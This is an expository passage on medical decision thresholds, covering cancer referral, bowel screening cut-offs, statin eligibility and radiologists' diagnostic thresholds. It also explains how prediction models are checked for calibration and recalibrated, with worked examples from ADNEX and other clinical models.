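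The previous guideline had no single threshold, and few of its recommendations corresponded to a cancer risk below 5%. The committee wanted earlier diagnosis and chose a 3% threshold after considering the clinical drawbacks and financial costs of more referrals. It used a lower threshold for children and young people but gave no figure, and it did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that family doctors can order themselves, such as chest X-rays.

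In a later reply to stakeholders' comments, NICE described the 3% threshold as a pragmatic consensus figure that stakeholders had found broadly reasonable. A commentary in Pulse Today objected that the panel had given no cogent argument for 3% and had relied on simple combinations of symptoms instead of assessing each patient's risk more fully. The second objection matters more for risk models, because some patients with a given symptom have a much higher risk than the average of 3%. NICE replies in part that most risk factors do not affect how cancer presents. In the evidence it reviewed, only age and, for lung cancer, smoking significantly changed how well symptoms predict cancer.

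### Bowel screening and the supply of colonoscopies

People aged 50 to 74 in England send in a stool sample every two years for bowel cancer screening, and a laboratory measures the blood in it with the faecal immunochemical test. Anyone above the cut-off is invited for further tests, usually a colonoscopy. In January 2026 the UK National Screening Committee announced that England was lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 micrograms of blood protein per gram of stool (*More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented*). Scotland has always used 80, and Wales had already moved to it, while Northern Ireland was still using 120.

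Researchers at the University of Sheffield estimated that lowering the cut-off would produce 36% more positive results each year and find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps. After 25 years there would be 867 fewer deaths from bowel cancer a year. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) gives similar figures, with 35% more colonoscopies and about 600 more cancers detected early, an increase of 11%. The extra colonoscopies would therefore find cancer only about a third as often as the existing ones. This is normal when a cut-off falls, because the newly flagged people have less blood in their samples. Most of the long-term gain comes from removing polyps before they become cancer.

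Harms and benefits alone would have justified a much lower cut-off. Cancer Research UK explains that the National Screening Committee considers 20 micrograms optimal but recommends moving towards it gradually, because colonoscopy and pathology services could not meet the demand. Even the move to 80 will take until March 2028, so that screening centres can recruit staff. Lincolnshire was in the first wave, starting in April 2026 (United Lincolnshire Hospitals, *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026*, 2026). After the change, a person with 50 micrograms will still not be referred for the colonoscopy they would get under the committee's optimal cut-off. The cut-off of 80 therefore reflects how many people the service can examine more than how anyone weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary colonoscopy.

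### Statin thresholds after a change of risk model

A threshold can also lose its original meaning when the model used to estimate risk changes. Doctors in the United States prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, to healthy people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is high enough. From 2013 they estimated this risk with the pooled cohort equations, which tended to overestimate it, and the guideline recommended a statin at 7.5% or more. The newer PREVENT equations typically give estimates 40–50% lower for the same person, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a summary of the current guideline.

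Two analyses estimated that using PREVENT with the old thresholds would reduce statin recommendations by 14 to 17 million adults. The researchers behind one of them called for a review of the thresholds with decision analysis or cost-effectiveness methods, as AJMC (2024) reported. In March 2026 the guideline writers adopted PREVENT and lowered the thresholds at the same time. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the new rules, and Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimate their effect from national survey data on 24,199 people:

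| | Ten-year risk, old equations | Ten-year risk, PREVENT | Change in adults receiving or recommended a statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin recommended | 7.5% or more | 5% or more | 3.0 million fewer |
| Statin also reasonable for lower-risk groups | 5% or more | 3% or more, or one of two new criteria | 20.8 million more |

Using the new equations with the old 7.5% threshold would have removed 10.4 million people from the first row. Lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million of them. Some loss remains because an old estimate of 7.5% corresponds to only about 3.8–4.5% on PREVENT, which is below 5%. An analysis reported by HCPLive (2025) likewise found that a PREVENT threshold of 4% most closely matched the old 7.5%. A man whose old estimate was 8% would now have one of 4–4.8%, and would move from "recommended" to "reasonable after discussion" without any change in his health.

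The increase in the second row comes mainly from a new criterion that lets adults aged 30 to 59 qualify if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. Most people between 40 and 59 meet it. The other new criterion is raised LDL cholesterol in adults aged 30 to 59. Other analyses from 2026 put the increase at 21.5 million (Patient Care Online, *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline Expands Statin Eligibility to 21.5 Million More US Adults*, 2026) and nearly 25 million (American College of Cardiology, *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*, 2026).

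The guideline writers gave two reasons for starting at 3%. First, about as many adults have a PREVENT risk of 3% or more as had an old estimate of 5% or more. This keeps the number of patients steady but does not show that the number was right. Second, they cited evidence from trials that benefits exceed harms from a risk of about 3%. EBSCO traces this evidence to a meta-analysis of people at lower risk. If statins prevented a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, 133 people at 3% risk would have to take them for ten years to prevent one event, compared with 53 people at 7.5%.

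Whether a statin is worthwhile at a given risk depends on its side effects and on how much people mind taking a daily tablet, so careful analysts can reach very different thresholds. In 2019 Wynants and colleagues, citing detailed analyses of harms and benefits, judged the US threshold at the time too low. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) recommends starting a statin at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% or more in adults aged 40 to 75 with at least one risk factor.

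### Inferring thresholds from past decisions

Researchers can also infer doctors' thresholds from their past decisions. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* does this for diagnostic imaging by separating differences between patients from differences in doctors' tendency to order a scan. This is difficult because a doctor who flags many patients may have a low threshold or may be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

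*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separates radiologists' skill from their diagnostic thresholds, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where chance largely determines which radiologist reads each X-ray. A radiologist at the 90th percentile of diagnosis rates would diagnose pneumonia in 12.3% of patients, compared with 8.9% for one at the 10th. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% at the 10th percentile of miss rates to 1.8% at the 90th.

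In the data, radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also missed more cases. If they had been equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer. Some radiologists therefore had to be on a lower ROC curve than others.

Chan and colleagues built a model in which each radiologist forms an imprecise impression of how ill the patient is and diagnoses pneumonia when that impression exceeds a cut-off. Skill is the correlation between the impression and the patient's actual state. It averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. How heavily a radiologist weighs a miss against a false positive can be inferred from their skill and diagnosis rate. On average, a miss counted 6.71 times as much as a false positive, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 1/7.71, or 13%. The weight ranged only from 5.60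 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to thresholds of 15% and 11%.

If all radiologists had the same skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same weights would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on misses.

Less skilled readers can have good reason to flag more patients. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and that two radiologists both flag patients whose risk is at least 13%. The skilled one finds 100 films suspicious, and 90 of these patients have pneumonia. The less skilled one finds 300 suspicious, and 80 of these patients have pneumonia. Their risk is 27%, well above the threshold, so flagging all 300 is correct given what this radiologist can see. With the same threshold, the less skilled radiologist has more false positives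 (220 instead of 10) and more misses (20 instead of 10).

Suppose the hospital tells the less skilled radiologist to flag only 100 patients, as the colleague does. With no way to tell the 300 suspicious films apart, the radiologist would catch about 27 cases and miss 73. If a miss counts 6.71 times as much as a false positive, the total harm rises from about 354 to 565. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, one fixed cut-off for all radiologists also did more harm than leaving them alone. Letting the cut-off vary with skill, while weighting misses and false positives the same way for everyone, brought a small gain. Combining the readings of two radiologists closed up to 35% of the gap to error-free diagnosis.

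The pattern may not hold when the disease is rare and a reader can barely tell who has it, because the best policy may then be to flag nobody. The weight of 6.71 also can't be treated as a pure value judgement, since incentives or readers' mistaken beliefs about their own skill would affect the cut-off in the same way.

### Whose risk tolerance should count

The figure of 6.71 describes what radiologists do, which may not be what patients would want. Wynants and colleagues say that physicians tend to judge outcomes differently from patients, and that patients' views matter more. Chest pain seems to be an example. Samuels and colleagues found that half of the clinicians they surveyed would accept a miss rate of at most 0.1%. The ACEP Now article suggests that patients who share in the decision may accept higher miss rates than physicians aim for.

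Patients' answers are not automatically a better guide, however. Medical Xpress' *Physicians and patients overestimate risk of death from acute coronary syndrome* (2015) describes a survey in which both groups overestimated the danger to patients with a possible heart attack and the benefit of admitting them. A patient who asks for admission at a risk of 1% may believe that the hospital removes the risk, in which case the answer reflects that mistake as well as the patient's attitude to risk. This is a reason to give both patients and physicians accurate figures before asking them.

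Physicians also have their own interests. Missed heart attacks are the leading cause of malpractice claims, according to Samuels and colleagues, and over 90% of physicians believe their profession orders more tests for fear of litigation. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), physicians said they would not have admitted 29% of their chest pain patients if there had been an accepted miss rate of 1–2%. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many admissions protect the physician more than the patient. The patient bears the risks of the stay, including hospital-acquired infection, which affects about 4% of inpatients.

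Regret probably lowers thresholds further. A physician who discharges a patient with a heart attack is likely to hear about it, whereas one who admits a healthy patient may never learn that the admission was unnecessary. The pneumonia data have the same asymmetry. Untreated patients who have pneumonia come back, but after antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had it. Researchers can build regret into a threshold by asking people to rate it. Someone who rates the regret over a missed cancer at 90 out of 100, and over an unnecessary operation at 10, would have a 10% threshold for operating. It is fair to use the patient's ratings, since the patient will live with the regret. A physician's ratings are harder to defend if they mainly reflect which mistakes are discovered.

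Payers have a claim to a say in the threshold because they must ration limited money and appointments. NICE considered costs when it chose 3%, and colonoscopy capacity determines the bowel screening cut-off. Wynants and colleagues say that an analysis that includes money should count costs to society, such as lost working time, and not only costs to the hospital or patient. Developers who build a cut-off into their software have the weakest claim because they neither bear the harm nor pay for the follow-up.

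It seems reasonable to let patients decide how to weigh harms that fall on them, and a public body decide how to ration a shared service. In practice, a single threshold often combines both decisions, so a patient who is refused a colonoscopy cannot tell whether the reason was a low risk or a shortage of staff.

### One threshold for everyone or many

A uniform threshold makes it easier to treat people alike. While Scotland used 80 micrograms and England 120, a person with a result of 100 would have been referred in Edinburgh but not in London. When NICE wrote its guideline, cancer referrals varied considerably, and differences between populations could not fully explain the variation. A fixed rule also lets an auditor check whether a practice referred the patients who qualified, and gives a physician some protection when a low-risk patient turns out to be ill.

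The same test cut-off can correspond to different risks in different patients. At 80 micrograms, an older person is more likely to have cancer than a younger one, so a uniform risk threshold would require different cut-offs for different ages. Similarly, in the pneumonia study, a fixed cut-off on radiologists' impressions did harm. Weighting errors the same way for all radiologists, but adapting each one's cut-off to their skill, did slightly better than current practice. The risk at which doctors act can sensibly be uniform, but this requires good estimates of each patient's risk.

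Such estimates can be hard to get. For prostate cancer, NICE reviewed fixed and age-specific cut-offs for the blood marker PSA and found the evidence very uncertain, because all the studies were in patients already referred to a specialist. It advised doctors to consider referral but did not make a stronger recommendation.

A uniform risk threshold can still raise questions of fairness. PREVENT, unlike the old US equations, does not use race as an input. With the switch to PREVENT, at the threshold for recommending statins, the share of Black adults receiving or recommended a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for White adults. Diao and colleagues warn that this could widen an existing gap, since Black adults in the United States already have higher cardiovascular mortality and are less likely to get the statins that guidelines recommend.

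The case for individual thresholds is strongest when the harms fall mainly on the patient and there is time to discuss them. Two women with the same 28% risk of ovarian cancer may reasonably choose differently if one is much more afraid of surgery. But a threshold meant to be individual may reflect the physician's habits instead of the patient's wishes. Cancer Research UK advises family doctors to follow the referral guidelines where appropriate while also using their clinical judgement or gut feeling, which leaves room for both to influence referral.

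The new statin guideline combines the two approaches. It recommends treatment for everyone with a risk of 5% or more and leaves the decision between 3% and 5% to a discussion between clinician and patient. A guideline for ovarian tumours could do the same with the limits that clinicians gave for ADNEX, recommending conservative surgery below 5%, advanced surgery above 40%, and a discussion in between, with 10% as the default threshold. The surgeon would then start by recommending advanced surgery to our patient, who could decline it.

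## Calibration: what it is, how it is measured and how it is corrected

A decision threshold has its intended meaning only if the model is calibrated, that is, if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Neither calibration nor good discrimination guarantees the other. A model that gave every woman in transIOTA a probability of 49% would be calibrated but would not help decide who needs advanced surgery.

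### Four levels of calibration

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* describes four levels of calibration, each of which implies all the weaker ones. Mean calibration requires only that the average stated probability equal the share of patients who have the condition. Weak calibration also requires that the probabilities be, on average, neither too close to 0 and 1 nor too close to the prevalence.

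"Calibration" usually means moderate calibration. Probabilities are moderately calibrated if, for every r, a share r of the patients with a stated probability of r have the condition. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r, where S is the stated probability and Y is 1 for patients who have the condition.

Strong calibration requires predicted risk to match actual risk for every combination of predictor values. Suppose a model gives each of 100 premenopausal and 100 postmenopausal women a 20% probability of cancer, and that 10 of the premenopausal and 30 of the postmenopausal women have it. Of all the women given a probability of 20%, 20% have cancer, so moderate calibration holds. Strong calibration fails because the actual risk is 10% in the premenopausal women and 30% in the postmenopausal women.

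Nobody can check strong calibration in practice, let alone achieve it. Even with only five bands for each numerical input, the nine inputs of ADNEX have 50,000 possible combinations, and the model's developers had only 5,909 patients. The statisticians who defined the four levels titled their conference abstract "strong calibration occurs only in utopia" (in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*). According to *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023), they also do not consider strong calibration strictly desirable and recommend aiming for moderate calibration instead. One reason is that a model flexible enough to fit every combination would also fit the noise in its data.

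### Measures and their weaknesses

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E ratio), the number of patients with the condition divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. In transIOTA, 434 women had a malignant tumour and the ADNEX probabilities add up to about 353, so the ratio is 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29). A ratio above 1 means that the stated risks are too low on average. Some researchers publish the inverse, for which a value below 1 means the same thing. *Models for predicting risk of endometrial cancer* reports expected-to-observed ratios of 0.55, 1.09 and 1.04 for the same model in three cohorts. The model predicted about 55% of the number of cancers that occurred in one cohort and slightly too many in the other two.

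The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). It is the constant that must be added to every patient's log-odds to make the expected number of cases equal the observed number. For ADNEX in transIOTA it was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01). A positive intercept means that predicted risks are too low, although *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* has the sign the wrong way round. Both the ratio and the intercept can be perfect when errors cancel out, for example when a model doubles the risk of one group and underestimates the number of cases in another by the same amount.

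The calibration slope measures the spread. Researchers fit the line

log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of stated risk

to the outcomes, and b is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1 the stated risks are too extreme, which is overconfidence, and above 1 they are too modest. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so its spread was about right. A much worse example comes from *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures*, where the slope was 0.46 in 140 new patients. The weakness of the slope is that it describes a straight line. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that a model can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 and still be wrong over part of the range.

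A calibration plot shows such errors. It has the stated risk on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Older plots sort patients into about ten groups, whereas newer ones draw a smooth curve through the outcomes. In transIOTA, the ADNEX curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, so the stated risks were too low across almost the whole range.

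*Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* gives an example of a less regular curve. The model, for patients with iron deficiency anaemia, was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, but a stated 30% corresponded to an observed 20%. The error affected few patients, because about 92% had a stated risk below 17.5%. It also makes no difference to a clinic whose threshold is, say, 5%, because the clinic would investigate those patients either way.

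Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it for a calibration plot. For smaller datasets, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope.

Machine-learning researchers often summarise the calibration plot as the expected calibration error (ECE). They group patients by stated probability, take the absolute gap between the average probability and the observed proportion in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. ADNEX had an ECE of 0.091, or about nine percentage points. The ECE does not show whether risks are too high or too low, and it depends on how the groups are drawn. It is also biased upwards in small samples. If 89 women, a tenth of those in transIOTA, each had a risk of exactly 20%, chance alone would typically produce between 14 and 22 cancers, so even a perfect model would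 have an average gap of about three percentage points.

The figures that Van Calster and colleagues give for ADNEX after recalibration show a trace of this bias. The ECE was 0.017, but the confidence interval, which they obtained by resampling the patients, runs from 0.019 to 0.050 and does not contain the estimate. The integrated calibration index (ICI), which averages the gap between each patient's stated risk and a smoothed curve, does not require grouping but still does not show the direction of the error.

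The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a significance test on ten risk groups, was long the standard check of calibration. Its p-value does not show the size or direction of the error, and a non-significant result in a small study is weak evidence of good calibration. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tried the test on simulated patients whose true risks were known. When the stated risks were off by one percentage point on average, the test detected the error only 35% of the time.

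### Too low overall, or too extreme

An intercept problem and a slope problem can have the same effect at one threshold and opposite effects at another. The table shows the actual risk for each stated risk in two cases. In the middle column, every predicted log-odds is 0.81 too low, as for ADNEX in transIOTA. In the right-hand column, there is no overall shift but the slope is 0.63, as Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues report for a model of coronary artery disease.

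| Stated risk | Actual risk, intercept 0.81 | Actual risk, slope 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 28% | 47% | 36% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 80% |

In both cases, a clinic that sets its threshold at a stated risk of 10% is operating at an actual risk of 20%. Its decisions imply a benefit-to-harm ratio of four instead of the intended nine. To operate at an actual risk of 10%, a clinic with patients like those in transIOTA would have to set the ADNEX threshold at a stated risk of 4.7%. If our patient with a stated risk of 28% belonged to that population, her actual risk would be about 47%, which is above the 40% at which clinicians would no longer recommend conservative surgery.

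These ADNEX figures use the intercept alone and assume the same shift at every level of risk. Including the slope of 0.93 would change them slightly. The direct search for the least harmful threshold in the same data gave 6% instead of 10%, which agrees fairly well with these figures.

Overestimating risk leads to overtreatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a study of two million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2 was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.771. The NICE version of the Framingham model had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At a 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham model would select 206. A health service that chose the model with the higher AUROC would therefore treat almost twice as many men as its threshold justifies.

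### Why models become miscalibrated

Overfitting makes predicted risks too extreme. A model that is too complex for its data partly learns chance patterns that do not recur in new patients, so it predicts risks that are too high for some patients and too low for others. In Ebrahim's simulation, a form of logistic regression designed for small samples had a typical calibration slope of 0.72 to 0.75 when fitted to 200 patients, 20 of whom had the event. With about six events among 200 patients, the slope fell to around 0.53.

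A change in the patients mainly affects the overall level. If only the prevalence changes, and patients with and without the condition otherwise look the same as before, every log-odds is wrong by the difference between the log-odds of the two prevalences. Ebrahim also tested models on real patients, for two outcomes whose frequency differed between the development data and the new population. Death or dependency after a stroke fell from 80% to 55%, which should give an intercept of −1.2, and the observed intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5. In a sepsis dataset, the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, which should give 1.5, and the observed intercepts were between 1.2 and 1.5.

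Prevalence does not always predict how well a model will be calibrated in a new setting, however. The coronary model with the slope of 0.63 came from centres where 31% of patients had the disease, and a hospital in Innsbruck tested it on a group where 44% did. The higher prevalence alone should have made its predicted risks too low there, but they were far too high, with an intercept of −1.04, so the patients must have differed in other ways. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) gives a similar example, a German score that predicts whether the heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest. In Germany this happened in 43.8% of cases. Two studies with similar rates, 44% and 50%, found poor calibration in some subgroups, while one with a rate of 28% found good calibration.

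Differences in measurement also matter. If a laboratory's test kit gave CA125 readings twice as high as those from the kits used to develop ADNEX, the score for advanced cancer would rise by 0.77 for every patient, almost as much as the whole shift in transIOTA. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) adds that both populations and measurements change over time, so good results in one study do not guarantee good results later.

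Many developers cause miscalibration when they rebalance the training data for a rare outcome until half the patients have it. They discard patients without the outcome (undersampling), duplicate patients who have it (oversampling) or generate artificial ones (SMOTE). The model then learns a prevalence of 50%. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with about 606,000 patients. One model predicted undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the people had. After undersampling, its AUROC was still 0.83, but its calibration intercept fell from −0.20 to −3.42. The change of −3.22 is almost exactly what would be expected from a shift in prevalence from 4% to 50%. When the undersampled model gives a risk of 50%, the actual risk is about 3%.

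Rebalancing did not systematically improve the AUROC across all the datasets. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* showed with simulations and ovarian cancer data that developers can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold.

Whether recalibration can undo the damage is less clear. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2025 simulation in which recalibration did not always work. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that one recalibration step was enough in five public datasets and that SMOTE improved discrimination by more than it worsened calibration. Andersen and colleagues used real clinical prediction tasks and more types of model, so their results are probably the better guide for hospitals. But they tested only rebalancing to equal numbers, and a milder ratio may do less harm.

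Training can make neural networks overconfident. It usually minimises the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by moving its outputs towards 0 and 1. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 95% to 99.8% cuts the loss from 0.05 to 0.002 without changing the classification. On new images, some of those near-certain answers will be wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives this as part of the reason newer networks are more accurate than their predecessors but also more overconfident.

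Some recent medical networks, however, were underconfident on the data used to check them. They include networks for cervical cell samples (*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, 2026), chest X-rays (*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, 2026) and brain scans (*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, 2026). The brain scan networks had been trained with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values and probably explains their underconfidence. Developers therefore have to check whether a network is overconfident or underconfident before they correct it.

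### How common it is

Most studies do not report enough to tell whether a model is well calibrated. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) found calibration results in 36% of 1,063 studies. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45. The models without reported calibration could be better or worse calibrated than the rest.

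When researchers have checked calibration, they have often found it poor. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested 104 models in 158 comparisons with new populations and found significant drops in performance and a substantial risk of harm. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* applied six existing model versions to 17,852 people in Norway. All six discriminated well, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, but overestimated the risk of high blood pressure.

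Ebrahim's simulation suggests that a model can be poorly calibrated even in the population it came from. He counted a model as weakly calibrated if its intercept and slope were within 0.1 of the ideal and its average risk was within one percentage point of the truth, or 0.3 points for rare events. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, the logistic regression and two of three recent neural networks for tabular data met this standard in 63–83% of samples. At an event rate of 3%, they met it in 35–50%. The standard is strict, and a model that narrowly fails may still be good enough for most decisions. But these models often failed even though 3,000 patients is more than the minimum of 323 to 1,845 that a widely used formula gives for these scenarios.

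### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match the observed frequencies in a given population. The common methods take the model's log-odds, L, and transform it:

| Method | New log-odds | Values to estimate | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | L + a | 1 | None |
| Logistic recalibration | a + b × L | 2 | None if b is positive |
| Temperature scaling | L / T | 1 | None |
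| Isotonic regression | A rising step function of L | One per step | Can create ties |

An intercept update corrects the overall level of the predicted risks. For ADNEX in transIOTA, it would add 0.81 to each patient's log-odds. Logistic recalibration also corrects the spread of the predictions. It is similar to Platt scaling, which is used in machine learning to turn raw scores into probabilities. These methods keep patients in the same order of risk, so the AUROC cannot change. Logistic recalibration of ADNEX left the AUROC at 0.911 and reduced the ICI from 0.094 to 0.014.

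Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by one number, T. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0% and 100%. For a model with two possible outcomes, temperature scaling is the same as logistic recalibration without an intercept, so it cannot correct a general shift that makes predicted risks too high or too low. A T of 1.6 would raise a predicted 10% from ADNEX to the correct 20%, but it would also lower a predicted 90% to 80% when the actual risk is 95%.

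The method suits neural networks whose only problem is overconfidence or underconfidence. In the study of cervical cell samples, it left the AUROC and accuracy unchanged to four decimal places. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes an exception for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. Applying a different temperature to each network before averaging can change the combined result.

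Isotonic regression assumes only that actual risk does not fall as the score rises. It orders patients by score and, wherever the observed frequency drops from one group to the next, merges the two groups into a single step in which everyone gets the same probability. This can correct an irregular curve that a straight line would miss, but it needs far more data than fitting a line because each step's probability is estimated from the few patients in it. Patients in the same step can also no longer be ranked against each other.

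Even the simple methods need a reasonable number of local patients. With 894 women, the confidence interval for the ADNEX intercept extended about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. With 100 women it would be about three times as wide, and the actual risk behind a stated 10% could then be from 12% to 31%. Ebrahim compared local samples of 100 and 500 patients. When the event rate had changed between populations, logistic recalibration on 500 patients reduced the average error from 20–22 percentage points to 1.4–2.3 for stroke and from 12–14 to 2.5–3.3 for sepsis. With 100 patients the improvement was smaller.

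Recalibration could make calibration worse when the patient population had not changed. For models trained on 500 patients, any recalibration on 100 more from the same population did so. For most models trained on 3,000, even logistic recalibration on 500 added 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points of error. Isotonic regression did worst with both sample sizes. A hospital should therefore first establish that a model is miscalibrated, and then, among the methods that can correct the error, prefer the one that estimates the fewest values.

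A correction fitted on one set of images may not work on another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* applied temperatures chosen for one chest X-ray dataset to a second dataset. The ECE did not consistently improve, and the networks became more confident in their wrong answers. In the brain scan study, the networks were right on 98–99% of the images used to set the temperature. That temperature pushed the probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which made them too extreme for the harder test images.

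If a model weighs its predictors wrongly for the new patients, adjusting its output will not be enough. The Innsbruck researchers re-estimated all the coefficients of the coronary model, which can also change how it ranks patients. They had data on 4,888 patients, more than most hospitals have.

### Calibration within subgroups

Good calibration overall can conceal opposite errors in different groups, as with the women before and after menopause. Researchers can check for this by drawing a separate calibration plot for each group. Van Calster and colleagues did so by menopausal status for ADNEX, and the developers of the malnutrition model mentioned earlier compared patients by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. Each plot needs several hundred patients, so small groups are hard to check this way.

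Calibration in every group does not produce equal error rates if prevalence differs. Suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 5% or 40%, is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000, and flags everyone above 10%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% risk | 500 | 900 |
| Patients at 40% risk (flagged) | 500 | 100 |
| Patients with the condition | 225 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 47% |
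| Specificity | 61% | 93% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |

The model gives the same output for any two patients with the same risk, yet it detects 89% of the cases in group A and only 47% in group B. More generally, the formula for the positive predictive value implies that if two groups have equal sensitivity and specificity but different prevalence, their positive predictive values must differ unless there are no false positives.

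To raise the sensitivity in group B to 89%, the clinic would have to flag about 711 of the patients at 5% risk. It would then have 19 false positives for each additional case it found, while at most nine are acceptable at a 10% threshold. If the benefits and harms are the same in both groups, equalizing the error rates would therefore mean treating patients unnecessarily in group B or missing cases in group A.

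But calibration alone is too weak a test of fairness. A developer with poor data on group B could assign every member the group's average risk of 8.5%. The model would still be calibrated in that group, but it would flag nobody and miss all 85 cases. Low sensitivity in one group can therefore result from lower prevalence or from the model having too little information about the group's members. Comparing discrimination within each group helps to distinguish these causes. If the model lacks information, the remedy is better data rather than a different threshold.

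### Measures that reward correct probabilities

Researchers often want a single number to compare models or to check whether recalibration has helped. The measure they use should be proper, which means that no probabilities have a better expected score than the correct ones.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for patients who have the condition and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. For a patient whose actual risk is p and whose stated risk is q, the expected score is

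p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second form shows that the score is lowest when q equals p. At an actual risk of 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating either 10% or 50% gives 0.25. If the measure used the absolute difference instead of the square, it would be improper. At the same actual risk, the expected absolute difference is 0.42 for a stated 30% and 0.30 for a stated 0%, so a model would score better by stating 0%.

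Brier scores from different populations are not comparable, because the score depends on prevalence. Predicting the prevalence for every patient yields 0.25 when half the patients have the condition and 0.09 when a tenth do. The score also combines discrimination and calibration, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer to assess these separately unless the aim is to compare models on the same patients.

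Recalibration improved the Brier score of ADNEX in transIOTA from 0.133 to 0.118. Accuracy and the F1 score, both popular in machine learning, became worse. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, or twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged patients and patients with the condition. At the 10% threshold the results were:

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
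|---|---|---|
| True positives | 414 | 427 |
| False positives | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Recalibration raised the predicted probability of cancer from below the 10% threshold to above it for 118 women, of whom 13 had cancer and 105 did not. The clinic accepts up to nine false positives per detected cancer, so detecting 13 cancers justifies up to 117 false positives, slightly more than the 105 that occurred. Recalibration therefore improved the decisions marginally by the clinic's own standard. The gain was small because only 11% of the 118 women had cancer, barely above the threshold.

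Accuracy fell because flagging a patient improves it only if her risk is above 50%. Flagging her improves F1 only if her risk is above half the current F1 value, which here is 41%. At a 10% threshold, both measures therefore get worse when a model correctly gives a woman a risk of 15% instead of 7%. The published version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), concludes that all classification measures are improper unless the threshold is 50% or equals the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues advise against judging models by accuracy or F1, but accept sensitivity with specificity, or the two predictive values together, as a description of what happens at a given threshold.

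## What is lost when a probability is reduced to yes or no

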